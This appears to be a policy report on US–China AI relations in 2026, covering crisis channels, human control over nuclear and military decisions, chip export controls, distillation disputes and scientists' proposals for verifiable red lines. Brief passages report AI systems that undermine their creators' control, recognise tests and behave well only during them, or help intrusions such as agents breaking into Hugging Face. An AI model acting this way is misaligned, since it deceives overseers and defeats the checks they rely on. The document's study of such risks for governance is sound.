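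The process would fail at different points if a Chinese company's agent entered a hospital in Ohio. American authorities might hear about it later than Chinese authorities would hear about a similar intrusion in China, because US federal law gives hospitals more time to report. The CAC could probably get answers from the Chinese developer the same day, but it would lose that advantage if the agent ran on published weights, because the developer would have no logs to hand over.

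### Hopes and doubts

American experts expect little from the dialogue but think it is worthwhile. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could support later cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more pessimistic. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees the talks as a way for the two governments to understand the risks and build some confidence.

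Chinese commentators tend to view the talks more favorably and to direct their doubts at American conduct. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press (*China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy. The United States had tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Wang's colleague He Weiwen told Global Times that it must deal with the friction it had created. A China Daily editorial welcomed dialogue on AI but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting exports.

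If McGuire is right, the competition itself is the obstacle and no American concession on chips would remove it, whereas He Weiwen's view implies that better American behaviour could make more progress possible. The record of 2026 fits McGuire's view somewhat better. The September talks went ahead despite accusations of theft in the spring, and Xi still raised AI safety with Trump in Shenzhen after the new chip rules in November, which suggests that Beijing does not treat export controls as a reason to walk away. But the talks have produced only a name, a schedule and a plan for a channel, and removing the controls would not by itself settle who should answer calls on that channel.

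The next few months can test Wang's hope that the contacts will become routine. The two militaries offer a modest example, with officers who meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air and to review how both sides have followed agreed rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. They met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and the meeting drew little attention. An AI channel with a few named officials, a written threshold and a yearly exercise would be just as routine, and would probably survive a change of president better than the Geneva talks did.

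## Human control of nuclear weapons and military force: the understandings of 2024 and 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (The American Presidency Project, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Two years later, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding that covers military force in general. The evidence for this second understanding is much weaker.

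### What the two governments wrote in 2024

The American account is in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Beijing published two accounts. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) reproduces the main one, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) adds detail from a spokesperson.

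| Subject | White House | China, main account | China, spokesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use" them | Same, but "stressed the need" | Same as the White House |
| Risks and safety of AI | Address the risks and improve safety | Not mentioned | Deal with the risks and make AI safer |
| Military AI | Develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | Adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude" |

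The sentence on nuclear weapons is almost identical in all three accounts, so the two governments must have negotiated it. Beijing also accepted the sentence on military AI but left it out of its main account, which suggests that it considered the nuclear sentence more important.

The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, but it appears in a passage about AI, and Sullivan called it a statement about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". He described it as a place to start, and saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was more worried about two nuclear powers that could agree on almost nothing in this area.

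The statement led to little. American and Chinese officials briefly resumed talks on nuclear arms in late 2023, but these had stalled by the Lima meeting, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Sullivan admitted he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

### What the nuclear statement leaves open

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the last step in a long process. Before a president decides, sensors must detect a possible attack, analysts must judge whether it is real, and commanders must present options with lists of targets. AI could do all of this work without breaking the agreement.

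Early warning is probably the most dangerous gap. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. If software had replaced Petrov and passed the alarm on as genuine, a human leader would still have decided whether to retaliate, as the Lima statement requires, but with false information and only minutes to act.

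Target selection raises a similar problem. A leader who approves a plan with several hundred targets cannot examine each one, so if an AI system chose them, the leader's control would amount to accepting or rejecting the whole list. Advice to commanders is even harder to regulate. If a system estimates a 90 percent chance of an enemy strike within the hour, the leader still makes the decision, but few leaders would feel free to ignore the estimate.

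The Pentagon's policy was already stricter than the Lima statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement has no equivalent to "informing", which covers at least some warning and advice.

A ban on AI in early warning would have been much harder to negotiate than the narrower wording, and might not have made anyone safer. Both armed forces want better warning systems, and good software might catch a false alarm that a tired officer would miss. A useful next step would be a rule against sending leaders any warning that relies on one AI system alone.

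### Bessent's account

In his CNBC interview of 20 November 2026, which Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes at length, Bessent described the understanding in three ways, which do not mean the same thing:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

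The versions would apply differently to a drone that hunts for tanks by itself after soldiers release it. The first would require a person to take part in choosing each tank. The second would allow the drone to choose, as long as destroying one tank is not a "major" action. The third would allow even a thousand such drones if a general had ordered the operation.

The governments have not said which version they mean. In late November, TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. They have yet to decide which actions count as major and how much human participation is enough.

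No written text of the understanding has been found. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for human control in Shenzhen, but he was speaking about the safety risks of AI in general. Chinese officials had used the phrase for months without referring to weapons. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi used it four weeks earlier in remarks about development, prosperity and global rules. Xi's words are therefore compatible with Bessent's account but do not confirm it.

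As of early December, Beijing is not known to have confirmed or denied the account. The White House had not answered a request for more information when Frudd's article appeared. Trump confirmed that he had discussed AI with Xi, but he spoke vaguely to Fox News of "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

Bessent's account is still useful evidence, because he attended the meeting, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China. But he is a finance minister describing a military commitment, and the list of participants in United Daily News includes no defence official from either country. Most likely, the two leaders agreed in general terms that people should stay in charge, and Bessent made this sound more definite than it was. Xi may instead have agreed to exactly what Bessent described and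 preferred not to publish it. However, Beijing published the nuclear sentence within about a day in 2024, so its silence this time is a reason to be cautious about Bessent's account.

### The three-power declaration

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first time the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers had met together. Global Times' *Full text* (2026) lists all four points of their joint declaration. The leaders called for reform of the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum products, and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. In the fourth point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

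The declaration does not mention AI. All three governments published it, in versions that differ mainly in the order of the countries' names, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). This gives it a much firmer basis than Bessent's account. Ronald Reagan had already used the declaration's sentence on nuclear war in 1984, and the United States and the Soviet Union adopted it jointly the next year.

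Leaving out AI was a missed opportunity. Russia has about as many deployed nuclear warheads as the United States and was not a party to the Lima statement. The three leaders could have added the Lima sentence to their fourth point without accepting any limit on their arsenals. They may have left it out because nobody proposed it, or because Russia or China objected. No public evidence supports either explanation.

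The promised dialogue could still take up the subject, and human control may be one of the easier items on its agenda, because a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear warheads does not require any country to give them up. Limits on the weapons themselves are harder to negotiate. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. China has resisted joining talks on a replacement while it builds up its smaller arsenal, which the Pentagon expects to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Trump acknowledged on the flight home how hard it is for a country with 4,000 warheads to offer to give up half.

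### Thirty seconds to approve

An artillery commander is watching a screen where an AI system has marked a vehicle at the edge of a village. The system identifies it as a missile launcher with 92 percent confidence and recommends an immediate strike because the vehicle is about to leave. The commander has thirty seconds to approve or reject the strike.

He can look at the picture and check that none of his own troops are nearby, but he cannot find out what the 92 percent is based on, ask whether the vehicle might be a fuel truck, or send anyone to look. If he approves, a human will have been involved in the decision under all three of Bessent's versions, even though the system found the target, identified it and set the deadline.

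The problem gets worse with repetition. At thirty seconds each, the commander can deal with 120 recommendations an hour. If one in twenty is wrong and he approves them all, he will order six mistaken strikes an hour. As he sees the system get it right 19 times out of 20, he will also have less and less reason to spend the full thirty seconds looking for a mistake. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions stay in human hands. He added that China's armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than their enemies, which would increase the pressure.

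A better definition would be based on whether the commander had enough time and information to disagree and could reject a recommendation without being punished. It would also specify what happens if he does nothing. A person is "involved" both in a system that holds fire until he approves and in one that fires unless he objects, but the first gives him much more control.

Even this definition could not set one minimum time for every weapon. A ship may have less than thirty seconds to shoot down a fast missile, and navies have used automatic guns for this purpose for decades. Requiring an officer to study the evidence first could get sailors killed, which few people would accept. Attacks on villages and decisions about nuclear weapons leave more room for delay, so the rules could require more human judgment in those cases.

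### A promise that nobody can check

Human involvement is a procedure, and the same console can run with or without it. An army could show foreign visitors the "approve" button, then change one setting after they left so that the system fired without waiting for approval. The records that would reveal the change are among the most secret an army keeps. Even with full access, an inspector would find it hard to tell whether a commander who approved 120 targets had thought about each one or had just pressed the button.

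The value of a promise that nobody can check depends on how much a government gains by breaking it, though such a promise could do harm if it makes one side careless. No leader wants software to start a nuclear war without permission, so Washington and Beijing both have strong reasons to keep the Lima promise even if the other side breaks it. In conventional war, they have a stronger incentive to remove human control. If one army's drones can attack without waiting for approval and the other's cannot, the slower side may lose, and each side will suspect the other of planning to remove the human first. An unverified promise is therefore fairly credible for nuclear launch and much less so for the broad understanding that Bessent described.

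Such a promise can still be useful inside each government, because a Pentagon lawyer or a Chinese general who opposes an automatic weapon can cite the president's promise. It also gives the two armed forces a reason to meet and compare what they mean by human control. The promise would be more useful if each country put it into its own public rules. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgment in military uses of AI, but Congress has not passed them. Frudd also reports that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command does not contradict Bessent's account, but Chinese planners will probably pay more attention to it than to a television interview.

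### China and wider agreements on military AI

China has been less willing to sign detailed texts on military AI than short statements of principle. The main international meetings on the subject are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in February 2023. China and the United States both endorsed the general call to action issued there. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither China nor the United States did.

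China's refusal in Seoul came just two months before Lima. A reporter who described the Seoul text as ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan would not explain, and said only that the two governments had not had this agreement a year earlier and now did. China may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, which covered much more than nuclear weapons. It may also have preferred to make the commitment directly to the United States, as an equal, rather than join a document that American allies had helped to draft. Both explanations suggest that short bilateral statements are more likely than long multilateral ones to secure China's agreement on military AI.

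Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks require consensus, so any member can block a result. In November 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, repeated that such weapons are politically unacceptable and called for a ban, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), a Russian state news report.

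China's position sounds close to his, but China defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. According to the paper it submitted that year, such a weapon is lethal, operates without any human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns to do things people did not expect. In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, and kept the unacceptable category similarly narrow.

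Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The ban would not cover the tank-hunting drone if its operators could call it back, or the artillery system with the thirty-second deadline, because a person presses the button. China could therefore support a ban at the UN, keep any promise Xi made in Shenzhen, and still build most of the autonomous weapons its armed forces are likely to want. American policy is similarly flexible, since the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation.

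## US chip export controls: limiting a rival while negotiating with it

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to keep the most advanced chips and the machines for making them away from China. It loosened the controls in January 2026, held talks with Beijing on AI in September, and tightened the controls again in November.

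### How the controls grew

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips a company needs a licence to export and announces how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses almost all of them, while under "case-by-case review" an applicant has a real chance of approval.

The first controls covered advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stopped Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) predicted that the controls would hold back China's military and surveillance capabilities. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that calculated quickly but exchanged data with one another more slowly, which kept them within the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on such chips.

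The bureau closed this gap in October 2023. It stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to control and added a limit on "performance density" to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). It also extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

In December 2024 the bureau turned to China's own chip industry with rules that it said would "further impair" the country's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI. The rules restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) described their aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI.

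### What China may buy and what it gets

The best Nvidia chip China can now buy with a licence is the H200, which is a generation behind Blackwell. Trump announced the change in December 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put it into effect on 15 January. The rule moves chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 to case-by-case review if their memory is also below a set speed. The processing score combines the number of calculations a chip can do each second with the number of bits in each. An H200 scores 15,832 and a Blackwell B200 about 36,000. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, scores 20,919, so the bureau seems to have set the limit just above it.

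The seller must show that exports will not delay any American order, and may ship to China no more than half as many chips as it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Few H200s have reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing has held them back. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese companies had American permission but that deliveries were negligible. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters later found that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending Chinese approval. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they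 could buy a limited number to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should favour Chinese chips to run the models.

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. The company sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, the average price would have been at most $4,000, far below what the chips sell for. Either Nvidia had not yet sold most of the stockpile or the stockpile is smaller than reported. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

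Chinese companies have ordered about 6 million of a weaker Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, which complies with the controls. They expect only tens of thousands within four months because Nvidia cannot make them fast enough, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. American controls, Chinese import limits and Nvidia's limited production all contribute to China's shortage.

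### The rule of 16 November

A Chinese company that could not import the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis named ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese clients.

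The rule that the bureau released on 16 November 2026 restricts this practice. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H200s would exceed the limit. If Chinese customers rent 700 of the 3,000 H200s in a Malaysian data centre, for example, they use about 11 million points, which is under the limit. If they rent 1,000, they use nearly 16 million, and the licence requirement applies. The centre cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between two linked sites.

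The supplier must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the centre will not answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, 90 days after the rule took effect on 19 November.

The rule also covers smuggling and chips that Chinese companies design but have manufactured abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for American companies that file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, under separate conditions.

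The rule has two surprisingly generous exceptions. A Chinese company can still rent chips inside the United States, because those chips are not exported. American officials can at least monitor a data centre on American soil and order it to cut off a customer, which is harder to do in Johor. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok's users.

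The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. The bureau now says that renting out chips in this way has been illegal since 2023. But it had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and it had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A court might ask why the bureau needed a new law if the rentals were already illegal.

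### China's replies and its own chips

China's Commerce Ministry objected the next day. It accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and departing from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted (reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). His complaint about jurisdiction has some merit, since the rule governs what a Malaysian company may do with computers it owns in Malaysia.

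Beijing had made similar protests in May 2025, when the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American controls. The department softened the warning to an alert about "risks", but the Chinese ministry still objected to American interference in how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China (Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025)).

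China's longer-term response is to replace American chips. Xi told the Politburo in 2025 to concentrate on advanced chips, and the import limits on H200s steer customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. The policy is expensive. By late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about US$900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Chinese companies would not pay this much if domestic chips could do the same work.

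### Distillation and access to American models

Chinese developers use American models as well as American chips. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. Companies often do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and repeated the accusation to a congressional committee a year later. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical data. The White House memo on "industrial-scale" theft followed that spring.

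Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, and outsiders cannot check its attribution without the underlying records. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to distill that model into smaller ones, so 150,000 exchanges might have improved particular skills but could hardly account for a whole frontier model. If the attribution is right, the case against MiniMax is much stronger.

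DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, its researchers wrote that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although web pages in their data contained text written by OpenAI's models. That is plausible, because such text is common online. The paper predates Anthropic's accusation and does not address it.

Distillation matters for safety because the copy may acquire a skill without learning to refuse the requests that the original refuses. It also makes technical cooperation harder, because an American company that suspects a Chinese laboratory of copying its model will not want to give that laboratory's testers extensive access to the model.

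American companies have responded by restricting who can use their models. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies, even if they operate outside China. In April 2026 it offered Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable at hacking, only to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix software flaws. This excluded most Americans as well as most foreign users, including those in friendly countries.

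In January 2025 the Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and the November rule formally removed the requirement. Developers still have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights.

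### Whether an American lead helps an agreement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended controls on safety grounds in a January 2026 essay, arguing that denying China chips for a few years would give democracies extra time to build powerful AI more carefully. Supporters of a lead over China also argue that a government that is behind and short of chips has more reason to accept mutual limits. Others want tight controls for national security reasons. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of undermining national security by doing too little.

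DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. His statement supports one premise of the argument for preserving an American lead, that export controls constrain Chinese AI developers.

On the other side, Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia stood to gain from sales, but the argument does not depend on his motives. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a related argument in January to defend selling H200s under conditions. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, has argued since before the 2026 talks that the controls make cooperation on AI risks harder. In China, Chen Hong of East China Normal University calls American policy "technological containment".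 If Beijing believes this, it will suspect that any proposal to limit frontier training is also meant to contain China.

American documents give China grounds for suspicion. The January rule, which loosened the controls, refers to the need to maintain "technological superiority" and to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's, but does not mention making AI safer.

The dates allow a rough test of whether controls drive China away from talks.

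| Change in the controls | AI diplomacy at about the same time |
|---|---|
| October 2023: tighter limits on chips | China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later |
| December 2024: limits on memory and chipmaking | Biden and Xi had made their nuclear statement two weeks earlier |
| January 2026: case-by-case licences for H200s | Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May |
| November 2026: limits on renting chips abroad | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later |

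China has kept talking despite the controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting at which Xi spoke of managing differences. But the two governments set up their dialogue in September, after the January loosening and before the November rule, so most of the year's talks did not take place under tightening controls. The separate session due in November would have been a better test of whether talks continue when controls tighten, but its outcome is unknown. Talks can also achieve little, as in Geneva in 2024.

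Beijing distrusts American motives, which matters most for an agreement that would require China to stop or delay something. But the controls do not seem to have persuaded Beijing that AI risks are an American invention. Chinese official guidance on loss of control became much more concrete in September 2026, after nearly four years of restrictions.

Huang's prediction about a separate Chinese supply has partly come true, but relaxing the controls did not reverse the change. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing restricted the imports. Perhaps three years of controls had already convinced Chinese leaders that Washington could cut them off again, in which case the November rule will have confirmed their fear. They might also have wanted a domestic chip industry regardless of the controls, as they want domestic industries in many other fields. The evidence fits both explanations, so selling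 more chips now would not necessarily keep China dependent on American ones.

An American lead over China in AI improves safety only if someone uses it for that purpose. CAISI's tests in 2026 put the best Chinese models it assessed about six to eight months behind leading American ones, and the controls probably explain part of that gap. But in September Trump rejected calls from American AI executives for a slower pace, and none of the published conditions for a chip licence requires the buyer to test its models for severe risks. The controls may give Washington leverage to seek safety commitments from China, but neither government is known to have proposed changing them in return for one.

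Politico reported that Scott Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue for the United States, also pushed through the November rule. According to the export-control bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before the deadline for data centres to obtain licences. The bureau will decide on those licences case by case.

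## Proposals for a US–China agreement that each side could check

In March 2024, two months before American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI, senior scientists from both countries and elsewhere agreed on five things that no AI system should do. They met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin had started the previous October. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of Baidu, works at Tsinghua University.

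IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the people who signed the first four statements. Most are academics, but they also include former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, a researcher from Anthropic, and senior figures from the Chinese developers Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun.

### Red lines and later statements

According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

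- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross another line

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from having an ability, even if it never uses it. The most advanced systems may already have reached the line on cyberattacks. Agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a regulator would have had to decide whether they could also cause "serious" losses, a term the statement does not define.

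The Beijing group also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Each state would register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or ability. International auditors would check each country's regulations, and AI from countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists also called for research on independent verification, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

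The Shanghai statement of July 2025 deals mainly with deception. Its signatories, who included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, wrote that some systems already undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring, called for systems that are safe by design, and proposed "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Deception makes those checks harder, because a model that recognises a test and behaves well during it can mislead a foreign inspector as easily as its own developer.

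The most recent dialogue, in London in April 2026, was narrower and more urgent. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which the scientists predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. A "legal compact" would make these thresholds binding. The scientists said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, but they asked each country to build its own testing capacity and proposed no inspections between states.

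Hinton and Bengio went further in October, when they and about 400 other researchers called for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not sign. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), he sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. Even if he is right, containment standards would be useful, because they are meant to prevent engineering failures.

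### What influence the scientists have had

After the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and to company executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm". This may have been politeness to famous visitors, and it is unclear whether any decision followed.

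There is better evidence that international forums in general have helped Chinese scientists at home. The Carnegie Endowment found that their presence at Bletchley and their signatures on a 2023 statement about the risk of human extinction made AI safety a more legitimate subject for Chinese policy. At least one expert with access to the top leadership shares the concerns raised in the dialogues. Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in April 2025, warned three months later that humans could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

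Six months after scientists at the Beijing dialogue asked states to register large training runs, TC260 recommended that China register AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. The dialogue may have contributed to this recommendation, but the idea was not new. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and TC260's recommendation has not become a rule.

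The scientists may have had more effect on companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the 2025 dialogue, and the head of Concordia AI signed the statement. These two organisations wrote the framework of red and yellow lines that DeepSeek drew on for its policy on severe risks. However, nobody has shown that the framework's red lines came from the Beijing statement. Zhipu's record is also a reason not to read much into signatures. Its chief executive signed in Beijing, yet the company, now Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 without publishing results on its safeguards.

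On the American side there is less to show. IDAIS's history of its first four dialogues records no similar meeting with the US government.

### From a shared vocabulary to a treaty

**A shared vocabulary of risks** would demand the least of the two sides. Liu Chong of CICIR, a Chinese think tank on international relations, proposed one in September 2026. Writing in *Foreign Policy* in August 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested organising the official dialogue around misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses, the categories used in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Bengio chairs. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, included shared terms in his *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a plan for quarterly talks in Switzerland. He drafted it with OpenAI's Astra model and doubted that politics would allow it.

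Agreeing on definitions would help each government better understand what the other means by words such as "incident" and *anquan*. The two governments would reveal little beyond which risks worry them, and they have already published much of that. There would be nothing to verify, but a country could agree on a definition of loss of control and then ignore the risk.

**Joint research** requires more of both countries because scientists can accidentally leak useful knowledge. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues looked for topics on which rivals could work together while giving away little. Verification is a good candidate, since neither country would trust a monitoring device that only the other had designed. Each side would gain equipment it could rely on in a later agreement, and would reveal some of its engineering skill but none of its models. Research on how to break a model's safeguards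 is a worse choice because an attacker could use the results.

Chinese and foreign researchers already meet in third countries. Contributors from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei took part in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which came out of a scientific exchange in May. But Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly, and some fear that attending a meeting could make later travel difficult. The Trump administration has been cautious even with allies, and until October 2026 it blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Joint tests of unreleased models with China are therefore a distant prospect.

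**Notice of large training runs** would apply the Beijing proposal between governments. Before a developer began a run above an agreed size, its government would tell the other the size and expected dates, and perhaps which safety tests would follow. Both governments would face fewer surprises and have more time to prepare their defences. But they would also reveal their companies' schedules, which would be useful to competitors and investors, so the notice might give only a size range and the expected quarter.

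Advance notice of AI training runs would be comparable to the notice China gave the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, which the Pentagon welcomed. A false notice of the launch would have been pointless because a missile launch is visible to everyone within minutes, but a training run is much easier to conceal. Neither government could give full notice of training runs today, because no Chinese or American federal rule requires developers to report them.

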